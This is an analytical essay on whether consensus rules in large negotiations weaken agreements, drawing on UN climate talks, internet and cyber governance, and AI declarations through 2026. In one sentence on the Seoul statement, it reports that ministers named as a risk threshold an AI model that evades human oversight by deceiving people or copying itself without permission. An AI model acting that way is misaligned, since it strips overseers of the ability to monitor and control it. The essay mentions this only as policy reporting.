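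Negotiators can create a benefit for members by restricting trade with everyone else. The Montreal Protocol bans imports of ozone-depleting substances from non-members, and members of the Atlantic tuna convention restrict imports of tuna caught by outsiders' ships. Belize, Honduras and Panama joined the tuna convention after owners of the affected ships pressed their governments to join. Across the 647 environmental agreements, each additional type of trade restriction was associated with about 15 per cent more new members and 23 per cent more amendments. Restrictions can also build support for stricter rules within the treaty. Some companies that had lobbied against the Montreal Protocol later made money from substitutes for the banned chemicals, and then wanted the protocol strengthened.

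In an AI treaty, a ban on importing models from non-members would put the most pressure on countries that sell models, chiefly the United States and China. It would work only if the members' market were large enough that sellers would join to keep it. Most states that don't develop models have none to sell, so they would be more likely to join if staying out meant losing access to chips or to other countries' models.

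## Consensus in climate and internet negotiations

The United Nations climate talks are an obvious test of Underdal's law because they have run on consensus for three decades with nearly every government taking part. Reluctant states have weakened texts there many times. In most of these cases, though, the state was a large power or had taken part from the start, and a much smaller negotiation would probably have included it too. Talks about governing the internet follow a similar pattern, with a partial exception in cybersecurity.

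### The climate convention's missing voting rule

Members of the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change, signed in 1992, were to settle their procedures at their first annual Conference of the Parties (COP), in Berlin in 1995. Depledge (2024), in *The challenge of consensus decision-making in UN climate negotiations*, recounts that officials drafted an ordinary UN voting rule, under which members would seek consensus but two-thirds of those voting could decide if every effort failed. Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and other members of OPEC, the oil exporters' cartel, refused it. American lobbyists with links to the fossil-fuel industry advised them, sometimes whispering in delegates' ears during meetings.

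The oil exporters wanted to stop a majority from adopting a treaty with binding emission targets for rich countries. Germany and an alliance of small island states had already proposed follow-up treaties with such targets, and a voting rule might have let one pass.

Before the Berlin conference, the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, a reporting service on UN environmental talks, listed China, Colombia, Iran, Nigeria, Venezuela and Zaire alongside Saudi Arabia and Kuwait as countries that wanted consensus. The United States and France wanted consensus for decisions about money, because developing countries could otherwise outvote the donors. UNFCCC's *Adoption of the Rules of Procedure* (1996) contains two rival versions of Rule 42 in square brackets, which mark disputed text. One version allows a two-thirds vote as a last resort, while the other requires consensus on everything of substance except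 finance.

The convention required consensus to adopt the rules, so opponents of voting could block them by objecting. The parties have applied the draft rules, except the one on voting, at every conference since. They still decide by consensus because they have never agreed on a voting rule.

Saudi Arabia formally joined the climate convention late, but it was a reluctant participant from the start rather than a newcomer that weakened an ambitious group. It had helped to negotiate the convention, and OPEC members were waving their nameplates in protest when the chair declared the text adopted in 1992. According to CSSN's *Decades of Systematic Obstructionism* (2023), Saudi Arabia then joined at the last moment that would still allow it to take part in Berlin, since it could do more to slow the process from inside than from outside.

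Petri and Karlas (2025), in *Climate Negotiations Under Scrutiny*, drew on interviews with participants and concluded that overloaded agendas and the consensus rule both hold back the climate talks, and that the rule often produces lowest-common-denominator decisions. Depledge agrees that a handful of objections has weakened or postponed countless decisions, but she notes that the parties still adopted the Kyoto Protocol and the Paris Agreement.

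### Chairs who overrule objectors

The convention doesn't define consensus, so a determined chair can sometimes declare it over an objection. In Berlin, Angela Merkel, then Germany's environment minister, brought down the gavel to start the negotiations that led to Kyoto while a group of OPEC members objected, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia Challenges Consensus Rule at Heart of UN Climate Talks* (2013).

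At Cancún in 2010, Bolivia alone opposed a package that included a new climate fund and brought countries' emission pledges into the UN system. The Mexican chair, Patricia Espinosa, adopted it anyway. According to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 29 November* (2010), she told the meeting that consensus gave every country the right to be heard but did not let one country veto 193 others. The delegates gave her a standing ovation.

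Bolivia wanted stricter limits than the Cancún text contained. The Hindu's *Mix of optimism, consensus and compromise at Cancun* reports that it refused to endorse any document without binding emission cuts, and that its ambassador said the text would lead to 4 °C of warming. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Daily report for 29 November 2010* (2010) records that Bolivia, India and Saudi Arabia defended the consensus rule on the opening day. Twelve days later, the chair overrode Bolivia's objection. A chair can therefore use this discretion against a state that wants stricter limits as easily as against one that wants weaker limits.

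Two years later, in Doha, the objectors did want weaker limits. Under the Kyoto Protocol, countries that emitted less than their quota could sell the spare units. Russia and Ukraine had large surpluses, mostly because their economies had shrunk after communism. Other governments wanted to limit the use of these units in the protocol's second period, from 2013 to 2020. Russia, Ukraine and Belarus tried to block the decision, but the Qatari chair declared it adopted before he appeared to notice Russia's raised flag, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 26 November* (2012).

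Russia is a nuclear power, but it had little to withhold from the countries that overruled it. It had already refused a target for the second period, as had Japan, Canada and New Zealand, so the others lost no emission cuts by angering it. By then, the protocol's targets covered only about 15 per cent of world emissions. Russia retaliated in 2013 by demanding a review of how the talks make decisions, and the dispute kept one of the convention's two permanent working bodies from working for a whole session.

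Chairs cannot always overrule objections. At Copenhagen in 2009, a small group that included the leaders of the United States, China, India, Brazil and South Africa drafted an accord. Six countries, including Tuvalu, which wanted a stricter temperature goal, stopped the full conference from adopting it. This is a fairly clear case of a large membership obstructing a deal among big emitters. But the delay was short, since the Cancún agreements included most of the same content a year later.

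The chair of an AI forum could overrule an isolated objection in this way, but the United States or China could ignore the decision, as Russia could have ignored a new Kyoto target.

### "Shall" and "should" in Paris

The final draft of the 2015 Paris Agreement said that developed countries "shall" continue to take the lead with emission targets covering their whole economies. In a treaty, "shall" normally creates a legal duty, while "should" only recommends. The American delegation insisted on "should". According to E&E News' *How the world solved the ‘shall’ crisis*, Secretary of State John Kerry warned that the United States could not support the agreement without the change. The French hosts presented the change as a technical correction, and the conference adopted the amended text.

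Whether this weakened the agreement depends on what the negotiators had already settled. Bodansky (2016), a legal scholar, describes "shall" as an error in a provision that was always meant to be non-binding. A negotiator for the Like-Minded Developing Countries, quoted in Third World Resurgence, disputed this, saying that his group and the wider bloc of developing countries had accepted the text with "shall" in it. He was shocked to hear the word called a mistake.

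Just Security's *The last-minute “correction” that might have saved the Paris climate accord* points out that the US delegation needed an accord the president could join without Congress, because neither two-thirds of the Senate nor majorities in both chambers would have approved binding targets. The least ambitious party on this point was therefore a founder of the convention and, at the time, the world's second-largest emitter. Its reluctance came from its own legislature, so it would have faced the same opposition in the Senate if it had negotiated only with China and the European Union.

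The concession did not keep the United States in the agreement for long, either. The country left in 2020, rejoined in 2021 and, as CFR's *The United States Exits Paris Agreement* reports, has now officially left again. Governments that soften an AI treaty to win over one American president would run the risk that the next one withdraws.

### Coal in Glasgow

At COP26 in Glasgow in 2021, the draft of the main political text called for faster efforts towards a "phase-out" of coal power without carbon capture. In the closing session, after objections mainly from China, India and South Africa, ministers conferred informally and changed "phase-out" to "phase down". Switzerland and others protested, but accepted the change to save the rest of the package.

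These objectors had obvious reasons, since China burns more than half of the world's coal, India is the second-largest user, and South Africa gets most of its electricity from it. All three had belonged to the climate convention since the 1990s. A club of the dozen largest emitters would have included at least China and India, the countries it would have needed most for an agreement on coal. The phrase "phase down" seems to have come from a still smaller group, China and the United States. In a joint declaration three days earlier, China had promised to "phase down" its coal consumption later in the decade.

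The dispute also shows that comparing drafts can be misleading. "Phase down" was weaker than the draft's "phase-out", but no earlier COP decision had called for any cut in coal power. Neither version set a date, so a government could have supported a "phase-out" without closing any plants for decades. The edit probably affected the conference's signal to investors more than it affected anyone's obligations.

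### The roadmap at Belém

In 2023, the COP in Dubai called on countries to contribute to "transitioning away from fossil fuels", without saying how or by when. Brazil, which hosted COP30 in Belém in 2025, wanted a roadmap for the transition. More than 80 countries backed the idea, according to UN DESA's *Belém COP30 delivers climate finance boost*, and the roadmap stayed in the draft until the final hours. The adopted text left it out and referred only indirectly to the Dubai decision.

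Saudi Arabia, Russia and their allies had threatened to let the talks collapse if the text mentioned fossil fuels, according to Health Policy Watch's *COP30 Ends With No Text on Fossil Fuels Phase-Out*. They were a small minority, but the roadmap would probably have failed under a two-thirds vote too. The same article reports that more than 100 countries declined to support the roadmaps. The convention has 198 parties, so two-thirds of them would be 132. Goodfellow (2026), in *Chris Bowen should put COP voting reform on the table*, cites a Carbon Brief count of 86 supporters, which is well short of that. Some of the 100 might have abstained, which would have lowered the number needed, but probably not by enough.

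Consensus is therefore a weaker explanation for Belém than it first appears. The large membership may still have mattered, because it included many poorer countries that sell fossil fuels or hope to, and many that would not plan a transition until rich countries had promised to pay for it. Perhaps half the members were reluctant, rather than the single state that Underdal's law describes.

Colombia then tried to use the consensus rule to get fossil fuels into the text, refusing in the closing session to accept one that left them out (Chase-Lubitz, 2025, *The 3 big outcomes of COP30’s final plenary*). Thirty years earlier, Colombia had been one of the countries that wanted consensus on all matters of substance. Its objection at COP30 held up the meeting but did not change the outcome on fossil fuels. Brazil promised to write the roadmap outside the formal talks, and Colombia and the Netherlands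 agreed to host a separate conference for countries that wanted to go further.

### No agreement in Antalya

A year later, the ambitious states did block the text. COP31, in Antalya, Turkey, ended two days late, on 22 November 2026, without an overarching political decision, for the first time since Copenhagen. Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026) reports that in the final hours the European Union, the United Kingdom and several climate-vulnerable countries rejected the proposed "Antalya pact", which had no clear reference to curbing fossil fuels.

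The oil exporters were ready to accept the pact because they had already removed what they disliked. Chris Bowen, the Australian climate minister who ran the negotiations, later said Saudi Arabia had insisted that the words on fossil fuels "must be out" (Goodfellow 2026, *The COP We Need #7*). The draft recalled the Dubai decision as a whole but left out its best-known phrase. It also added a target for carbon capture, a technology that could let countries keep burning oil and gas. The Marshall Islands' lead negotiator said afterwards that she would sleep well because she had not signed the pact.

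Observers disagree about how many countries were on each side. European Parliament Research's *COP31 climate change conference* (2026) counts more than 130 parties that refused the text. Chatterjee and Kung (2026), in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, blame the European Union for demanding a roadmap that it knew others would reject. They dispute its claim of 130 supporters, reporting that more than 100 developing countries did not back the roadmap and that many were willing to adopt the pact. The European Parliament's research service and the network behind the second account, which campaigns for developing countries, each have a side in the dispute. The figures also measure slightly different things, because a country could reject the draft without wanting the roadmap. It seems clear that the small island states and the poorest countries were each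 divided internally, so neither bloc can be counted as one ambitious party.

The refusal makes sense because the Dubai decision, with its explicit call to move away from fossil fuels, would still stand if the pact failed. The European Union and the Marshall Islands could therefore let the new text fail and still keep that call. Ambitious states negotiating a first AI limit would have no earlier agreement to fall back on.

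Blocking the pact left the conference without agreement on its programme for faster emission cuts or on guidance for future national pledges, although delegates did adopt many separate decisions, including steps to help workers through the energy transition. The states most exposed to climate change had prevented a weakening of the written commitments, but oil production continued as before.

The collapse has revived interest in voting. Panama had warned that it would object to any outcome that did not open a path to majority decisions, according to *The COP We Need #6* (Goodfellow, 2026). Changing the rules of procedure takes consensus, but three-quarters of those voting can amend the convention itself. In 2011, Papua New Guinea and Mexico therefore proposed an amendment that would allow most decisions by the same majority. The amendment would apply only to countries that ratified it, and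 only after three-quarters of all the parties had done so. The proposal has never had enough support, and the Antalya conference put it on hold again on its opening day.

### How the temperature goal became stricter

The temperature goal in the Paris Agreement is the strongest evidence against a general rule that large consensus talks weaken limits. In 2009 the big emitters favoured limiting warming to 2 °C. Six years later, 195 countries and the European Union agreed to keep warming "well below" 2 °C and to pursue efforts to limit it to 1.5 °C. The pressure for 1.5 °C came mostly from small states with hardly any emissions.

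The small islands achieved this in stages. At Copenhagen, they and many of the poorest countries demanded a limit of 1.5 °C, because rising seas could make low-lying islands uninhabitable. The accord didn't adopt that limit, but it included a promise to consider it in a later review. The Cancún agreements made the review a formal process that would start in 2013, finish by 2015 and take account of the latest science. This allowed the small states to reopen the question just before the next big treaty was due.

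The review included two years of discussions between scientists and government delegates. Their 2015 report concluded that 2 °C was not safe and that governments should treat it as an upper limit and stay below it if possible. The islands could then cite an authoritative source when others called their demand a bargaining position.

They also found allies among richer countries. In mid-2015 Tony de Brum, the foreign minister of the Marshall Islands, quietly assembled a group of ministers that became known as the High Ambition Coalition. During the Paris conference it announced the support of the European Union and 79 African, Caribbean and Pacific countries. The United States joined the next day, and Brazil joined shortly before the conference ended. More than 100 countries eventually took part. China, India and Saudi Arabia did not, but because poor and rich countries were now making the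 demand together, they could no longer present it as a Western attempt to limit their development.

Small island states also wanted the treaty to address the damage climate change would do to them, and the United States feared lawsuits. The agreement gave the subject its own article, but the accompanying decision specified that the article provides no basis for liability or compensation. Vulnerable countries therefore gave up a potentially valuable claim in the same package that contained the goal. It is hard to know how directly they traded one for the other, but the United States would probably have refused the article without that clause.

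In the simple model of consensus, adding strict states can never raise the ceiling on how strict an agreement can be. The Paris goal is consistent with this, because the reluctant states had to accept it too. They had become willing to tolerate a stricter goal, and the islands helped to bring that about by providing scientific support, isolating opponents and making refusal embarrassing, as other governments had done to the United Kingdom over power-station pollution.

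### Why national duties stayed voluntary

The reluctant states could tolerate the goal because it required little of any one of them. It applies to the world's temperature, so no country alone can meet or break it. Each member chooses its own target, but must submit a national plan every five years and pursue measures to achieve it. When the Paris conference opened, most countries had already announced their plans, which together implied roughly 3 °C of warming. The conference adopted a tighter goal without changing those plans.

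Binding targets would have needed the consent of the same governments that accepted the goal. The United States could not get them through the Senate. China and India objected to an agreement limiting their emissions when richer countries had caused most of the problem. Rajamani, a law professor who advised the UN secretariat on drafting the agreement, points out that many of its provisions provide context or reassurance and create no rights or obligations. Biniaz's *Comma but Differentiated Responsibilities*, a collection of examples from her years as a climate negotiator, describes deliberate imprecision as a standard tool for getting a text adopted.

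The agreement could therefore set a strict goal and still be fairly shallow by Downs and colleagues' definition of depth. Non-emitting states got the number they wanted because they did not also insist on dividing it into national quotas.

A collective goal can still have effects later. The Paris conference asked the UN's scientific panel for a report on 1.5 °C, which was published in 2018 and led many governments to aim for net zero emissions around the middle of the century. At that year's COP, Russia, Saudi Arabia and the United States were among the countries that refused to "welcome" the report, which suggests they thought it mattered. Vanuatu, a Pacific island state, then led a campaign for an advisory opinion from the International Court of Justice. In its opinion, issued in July 2025, the court treated 1.5 °C as the Paris Agreement's main temperature goal and found that countries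 do not have complete freedom over their plans, which must be capable of contributing adequately to that goal. The opinion isn't binding, but Vanuatu's climate minister was already citing the court's findings in Antalya.

The small states made the world's stated limit on warming stricter, but they could not make the largest emitters keep to it. According to European Parliament Research, the UN's environment programme now considers it unavoidable that warming will exceed 1.5 °C.

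### An internet forum without power to decide

In internet negotiations, the most reluctant state was often the one that already controlled what the others wanted to govern. By the early 2000s the internet depended on a central directory of address endings such as .com and .uk. ICANN, a non-profit organisation in California, managed the directory under an agreement with the US Department of Commerce, which had to approve any changes to the directory. Many governments disliked this arrangement, and at the UN's World Summit on the Information Society, held in Geneva in 2003 and Tunis in 2005, China, Brazil, Iran and others called for an intergovernmental body to supervise the directory instead. The European Union moved towards their position shortly before the Tunis meeting.

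The United States refused. It had announced a few months earlier that it would keep its role, and it could do so whether or not the summit agreed. The compromise, the Tunis Agenda, created the Internet Governance Forum, where governments, companies and civil society could discuss problems. The agenda expressly gave the forum no oversight function, no binding powers and no part in running the internet.

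At the summit of more than 170 countries, those asking for more international control were mostly newcomers to internet governance, and the United States, the founding power, refused. It stood to keep its authority if the talks failed. A negotiation between the United States and the European Union alone would probably have ended much the same way, so the number of countries does not seem to explain why the summit settled for the lowest common denominator.

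The compromise lasted. The United States gave up its formal role in 2016, but only on condition that no government or intergovernmental organisation replaced it. In December 2025, the General Assembly completed its twenty-year review of the summit and made the Internet Governance Forum, which had been set up to avoid a deadlock, permanent. It adopted the text without a vote, but its members still disagreed too much about the forum to give it the power to make binding decisions.

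### A vote in Dubai

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency, tried to update a 1988 treaty on international telephone traffic at a conference in Dubai in December 2012. Russia, China and several Arab states wanted the new version to give governments a larger role in the internet. The United States and its allies wanted to keep the internet out of the treaty. The head of the ITU had promised that the conference would decide by consensus rather than by vote.

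That promise did not last. Late one night the chair asked for the "feel of the room" on a resolution about the internet, and declared it adopted after delegates raised their nameplates. The following evening, after a dispute over a clause on countries' right of access to telecommunication services, Iran called for a formal vote. The clause passed by 77 to 33, with 8 abstentions. The United States then said it would not sign the treaty, as did the United Kingdom and Canada. Of the 144 delegations entitled to sign, 89 did so at the conference.

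In Dubai, the states that wanted more regulation had a majority, so they could ignore the objectors and keep their text. But the treaty then applied only to the countries that accepted it, while the others remained under the 1988 rules. Because many of the largest internet companies were American, the new provisions lost much of their potential effect when the United States refused to accept the treaty.

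Whether the refusers were the least ambitious is also debatable. They were by Hovi and Sprinz's measure, because they accepted the least international regulation. But they argued that the treaty would help governments censor and monitor their citizens. They saw it as a move in the wrong direction, so a milder version was not necessarily better. A strictness scale from 0 to 10 works well for a computing limit but badly for a dispute like this one.

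### Cyber norms in small groups and large ones

The UN's talks on state behaviour in cyberspace come closer to an experiment on the effect of adding countries, because groups of very different sizes have discussed much the same questions. From 2004 the UN convened small groups of government experts that worked by consensus, and from 2019 it also ran working groups open to every member state.

| Period | Countries | Result |
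|---|---|---|
| 2004–2005 | 15 | No agreement |
| 2009–2010 | 15 | Agreed report |
| 2012–2013 | 15 | Agreed report |
| 2014–2015 | 20 | Agreed report, with 11 voluntary norms |
| 2016–2017 | 25 | No agreement |
| 2019–2021 | 25 | Agreed report |
| 2019–2021 | Open to all 193 | Agreed report |
| 2021–2025 | Open to all 193 | Agreed report and a permanent forum |

Two of the six small groups failed, and neither of the two open groups did. With so few cases this could easily be luck, but if each extra country brought a serious new risk of a veto, one would expect the open groups to fail more often.

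The failure in 2017 is better evidence for the pessimistic view. The group had just grown from 20 countries to 25, and Cuba, which had not been in any earlier group, publicly rejected the draft. The United States and its allies wanted to spell out how existing international law applies to cyberattacks, including the right of self-defence and the law of armed conflict. Cuba objected that this would turn cyberspace into a theatre of war and help to justify military retaliation. But disagreement among the large powers would probably have caused the failure even without Cuba. Russia and China, which had served in every group, had similar objections, and a Russian official also criticised the draft afterwards.

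In its 2021 report, the group of 25 noted that international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war, applies to cyber operations during armed conflicts. The open group dropped a similar reference from its own report that year. The United States, Russia and China took part in both groups, so disagreement among them cannot easily explain the difference. The most natural explanation is that the open group also included Cuba and other countries that opposed the wording. The smaller group finished two months later and could build on what the larger one had agreed, but the difference is probably the clearest sign of procedural loosening in any of these cases.

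Widening the membership made the text slightly vaguer but committed many more governments to it. Both groups still endorsed the 11 norms of 2015, such as not damaging another country's critical infrastructure in peacetime. The second open group ended in July 2025 by agreeing on a permanent forum that will also decide by consensus. The norms remain voluntary. Russia has long wanted a binding treaty, while the United States and its allies have resisted one, a disagreement that dates back to the first small group.

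### What carries over to AI limits

In most of these cases, a state with a large stake in the regulated activity was the least willing to accept a limit on it. China and India resisted limits on coal, Saudi Arabia on oil, and the United States on its control of the internet's directory. The equivalent states in AI are the United States and China, so excluding other countries would not remove the main source of reluctance.

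Saudi Arabia's record in climate negotiations should worry supporters of a universal forum. It depends so heavily on oil that it has resisted strong action for thirty years. It is neither a superpower nor the largest emitter, and a negotiation between the United States and China would not have included it. A country that earns a large part of its income from hosting data centres or making chips might play a similar role in AI negotiations. Some Gulf states are already building very large data centres for American AI companies. If one of them came to depend on frontier training, it might oppose a limit that the United States and China could both accept, and a consensus forum would give it a veto.

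Most countries would have less reason to resist an AI limit than a climate one. Every country burns fossil fuels, so a real phase-out would impose some cost on nearly all of them. A cap on frontier training would currently require cuts only from companies in a few countries. Fewer governments would therefore probably object than the climate record suggests, although some might still fear losing access to useful models, much as developing countries in Antalya feared signals that could harm their economies.

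The small islands' success is harder to copy in AI negotiations. Non-developer states could plausibly persuade the world to declare that nobody should build an AI system that humans cannot control. But if each country then chose its own safeguards, as under the Paris Agreement, the strict declaration might not lead to strict duties. Lenient duties would matter more for AI than for emissions, because one developer state's weak safeguards could undo everyone else's efforts.

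AI negotiators may also have less time. The islands took six years to get from Copenhagen to Paris, and seven more passed before any court was asked to interpret the goal's legal effect on national plans in this way. If efficiency kept improving at the sixfold yearly rate that Ho and colleagues estimated, a campaign that slow could win a limit on computing power long after companies had stopped needing so much of it.

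By 1995 the oil exporters could see which treaty Rule 42, the voting rule, might be used to adopt, and they have kept it in brackets, unadopted, ever since. Governments that want a fallback vote in an AI forum would therefore have a better chance of getting one before there is a specific limit to vote on. The vote would not bind a developer state that refused to sign, as Dubai showed, but it would stop a country like Cuba from removing a sentence that the large powers had already accepted.

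## What AI declarations say with few and with many signatories

Since 2023, governments have issued a series of ten joint texts on AI, some backed by fewer than ten states and others by nearly every state in the world. These texts are the most direct evidence on whether larger groups write weaker texts about AI. Only one is a treaty, and none contains an AI limit in the full sense, although two refer to thresholds to be worked out later.

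| Text | States | United States and China | How it was adopted | Mentions thresholds? | Binding? | Provision for checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | 28 and the EU | Both | Agreed at a summit | No | No | None |
| General Assembly resolution, March 2024 | All 193 UN members | Both | Without a vote | No | No | None |
| Council of Europe convention, May 2024 | 57 and the EU negotiated it | US only | By the organisation's member governments | No | Yes, once ratified | Regular reports to the other parties |
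| Seoul ministerial statement, May 2024 | 27 and the EU | US only | Agreed at a summit | Yes, for later definition | No | None |
| Paris summit statement, February 2025 | About 60 | China only | Signed at a summit | No | No | None |
| New Delhi declaration, February 2026 | 86 at its release | Both | Endorsed at a summit | No | No | None |
| UN Global Dialogue summary, July 2026 session | 163 sent delegations | Both attended | Written by two co-chairs | Not among its areas of convergence | No | None |
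| Call for Control, September 2026 | 20 and the European Commission | Neither | Signed by individual leaders | Yes, undefined | No | Proposes an institution to enable it |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | 9 on the first official list | Neither | Signed by leaders and companies | No | No | Outside evaluation "where appropriate" |
| Bridgetown Call to Action, November 2026 | No count reported | Not reported | Issued at a summit | None reported | No | Hosts want independent evaluation |

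The number of states does not measure the same thing in every row. Any UN member could have objected to the General Assembly resolution and forced a vote on it, while a government that disliked the Call for Control could only decline to sign.

### From Bletchley to New Delhi

At the first AI summit, held at Bletchley Park in England, the United States and China joined 26 other countries and the European Union in a declaration about frontier AI. It praised AI's opportunities and warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm", in a passage that Natorski quotes. The remedy was much milder, since governments gave frontier companies a special responsibility for testing their systems but named no result that would oblige a company to stop.

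Six months later, ministers in Seoul went further and pledged to identify the thresholds at which a model's risks would be severe without suitable safeguards. Their examples included a model that could meaningfully help non-state groups make or use chemical or biological weapons, and one that could evade human oversight, for instance by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. The ministers did not set the thresholds, but hoped to have proposals ready before the next summit, in France.

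The number of countries cannot explain the change, because the two groups were nearly identical. Brazil, China and Ireland backed the Bletchley text but not the Seoul one, while Mexico and New Zealand signed only in Seoul. China's absence could explain the change, but so could six more months of work on how to test models. The United States, home to more frontier development than China, accepted the language on thresholds. The leaders of ten countries and the EU issued a shorter declaration at the same summit that did not address thresholds, so in Seoul, at least, the larger group produced the stricter text.

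The Paris statement of February 2025 did not include the promised thresholds and was mostly about making AI inclusive and sustainable. China and India signed it. The United States and the United Kingdom refused, apparently for different reasons. The American vice-president, JD Vance, used the summit to warn against excessive regulation. The British government complained that the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not adequately address national security. Britain therefore seems to have wanted more from the statement, at least by its own account.

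A year later, the United States, the United Kingdom and China all endorsed the New Delhi summit declaration. It supported secure and trustworthy AI and listed voluntary projects for sharing tools and knowledge, but required nothing of companies building frontier models. The United States had accepted a reference to thresholds at Seoul in 2024 but avoided any afterwards, because its government changed between the Seoul and Paris summits.

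The host's aims seem to explain these declarations better than the number of countries attending does. Britain called its meeting a safety summit, France an action summit and India an impact summit, and the declarations reflected those themes. This is the agenda-setter's advantage that Hovi and Sprinz described. The host writes the first draft, and most governments would rather sign a tolerable text than disrupt the end of the summit.

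The General Assembly's resolution of March 2024 does not fit the pessimistic view well. The United States drafted it, more than 120 countries including China co-sponsored it, and all 193 members let it pass without a vote. Most of it concerns sustainable development, and it leaves out military AI. But it also calls on states not to use, or to stop using, AI systems that cannot be operated in compliance with international human rights law. That provision is closer to a prohibition than anything in the other declarations in the table, and the resolution had the support of the most states. They could accept the provision easily because each government decides for itself which systems it covers.

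### How the Council of Europe convention lost a duty on companies

We can only tell whether a text weakened during negotiation by comparing its drafts. The best documented case is the Framework Convention on AI of the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the European Union. Its members negotiated the convention with the EU and 11 other states, including the United States, Canada, Japan, Israel, Costa Rica and Uruguay.

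The main dispute was over whether to cover private companies. An early draft, made public in February 2023, applied to AI systems under the responsibility of either public bodies or private companies. By December 2023, the draft contained competing versions of the article on scope. Press reports described the United States as the leading opponent of full coverage, with support from the United Kingdom, Canada and a few others. These governments wanted the duties to apply to public bodies, with each state choosing whether to extend them to companies. The European Commission, which was then completing the EU's own AI Act, wanted to keep companies covered.

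The record of who asked for what is incomplete. In early 2023 the negotiators moved the drafting into a group that excluded civil society observers, reportedly at the American delegation's request, so outsiders have had to rely largely on leaks.

The final text, adopted in May 2024, was a compromise. States must apply the convention to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For other companies, a state must "address risks and impacts" in keeping with the convention's purpose. It declares whether it will do so by applying the convention's rules or by taking "other appropriate measures", and it can change that declaration later.

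| Stage | What the text required for private companies |
|---|---|
| Draft of early 2023 | The same rules as for public bodies |
| Draft of December 2023 | Disputed, with alternative versions |
| Final text, May 2024 | The same rules or "other appropriate measures", as each state chooses |

Adding states did loosen this agreement. If the EU's members had negotiated alone, they would probably have kept the early version, since they were about to impose much heavier duties on companies through the AI Act. But the United States, which has more leading AI companies than any other country, pressed hardest for the change. Costa Rica and Uruguay were also new to the Council of Europe's talks, and the reports do not attribute the change to them. Some of the reluctance came from the United Kingdom, a founding member of the organisation.

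The United States got its way without a veto. It is not a member of the Council of Europe and had no vote in the committee of member governments that adopted the treaty. Its influence came from the prospect that it would not sign, which would have left most frontier AI companies in a country outside the treaty. In Underdal's revised terms, the Europeans treated the United States as close to indispensable. It signed in September 2024, but signing alone does not bind a state to carry out the treaty.

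The negotiators made this concession by letting each state choose its own method, rather than by lowering a common standard for everybody, so a European government can still apply the full rules to its companies. Gilligan recommends this kind of differentiation, and here it protected the Europeans' ambitions fairly well. It did much less to protect the agreement's global effect, because the state with the most companies to regulate can choose the lighter duty.

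The convention is only a partial guide to limits on frontier AI. It concerns human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and it mostly exempts systems still in research, so a long training run would usually fall outside it. The closest it comes to a limit is requiring each state to assess whether certain uses need a moratorium or a ban, and each state makes that judgment for itself too.

### The Global Dialogue and its summary

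The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance is the closest to the universal forum that pessimists worry about. The General Assembly created it by consensus in August 2025. Delegations from 163 countries took part in the first session, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*.

States did not negotiate an outcome. The two co-chairs, the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, finished an 18-page summary in September, which the Center on International Cooperation presents as a guide for the next session. The co-chairs identified four areas of "emerging convergence", reproduced in UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*:

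1. AI promises a great deal for development, provided that countries weigh its opportunities against its risks and build their own capacity.
2. Gaps in computing power, data and skills still shape which countries can develop, govern and benefit from AI, so investment and cooperation are essential.
3. Governments must consider human rights, and especially the protection of children, at every stage of an AI system's life.
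4. No single government, company or institution can govern AI alone, and the UN is a distinctive place to work on common approaches.

None of these limits what a developer may build. The omission is more noticeable beside the session's agenda. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes its four themes: opportunities, the AI divide, safe and trustworthy AI, and human rights with human oversight. Three of these themes correspond closely to an area of convergence, but safety has no area of its own. Its nearest match is the general support for cooperation and "interoperable approaches" in the fourth area.

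On the first day, Secretary-General António Guterres asked for common baselines for frontier systems and common methods to verify them, a session co-chair recalled in a United Nations transcript. According to CADE's *Civil society read‑out report on inaugural United Nations Global Dialogue*, civil society coalitions wanted the summary to include red lines, such as bans on social scoring, AI that uses lethal force, and AI that makes chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats worse.

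The two ambassadors who wrote the text probably did not hear enough support for thresholds to call it convergence. The result does not fit the explanation that it was the lowest common denominator of 163 countries, because Underdal's law requires a text that a reluctant state can block. The ambassadors could have reported strong support for thresholds even if a dozen governments disliked it. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026) reaches a similar view from the states' own statements, in which the recurring theme that could produce commitments was universal access to AI technology. Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only group in the written consultations to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first.

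Inexperience may also have played a part. Guterres later said that 111 of the participating countries had never before taken part in any discussion on AI, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). That is about two-thirds if 163 is the right total. A government at its first such meeting is more likely to have a position on its own shortage of computers than on the level of capability at which training should stop.

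Consensus probably mattered earlier, when 193 states agreed on the Dialogue's purpose. Chatham House's *Can the UN’s new AI governance efforts weather the AI race?* (2025) describes the Dialogue and its companion scientific panel as "deliberately cautious" and designed to withstand the dynamics of an AI race. Like the Internet Governance Forum twenty years before, a forum for exchanging views threatened nobody. If the number of states weakened anything here, it was probably the mandate rather than the summary.

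That could change at the Dialogue's next session, in May 2027. The Center on International Cooperation writes that the next co-chairs are expected to work towards common understandings on priority areas. Any such text would give governments specific wording to object to. Tanner and colleagues note that the Dialogue currently has no mandate for sessions after that one.

### Twenty countries call for control

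Two weeks after the co-chairs finished their summary, a much smaller group published a more demanding text, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). The leaders of Norway and Finland launched it with leaders or foreign ministers from 18 other countries and the president of the European Commission. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) gives the number of countries as 21, perhaps because both the president and the prime minister of Finland signed.

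The group was small but varied. It included Germany, Canada, Australia, Kenya, South Africa, Kazakhstan, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates. The United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India did not sign.

The one-page text contains three requests. Companies should adopt transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before release, and give qualified outside evaluators enough access to judge the risks. Governments should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents, and ensure every region has access to scientific expertise. UN members should build on existing mechanisms and "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification, and convene states when a model crosses a capability threshold.

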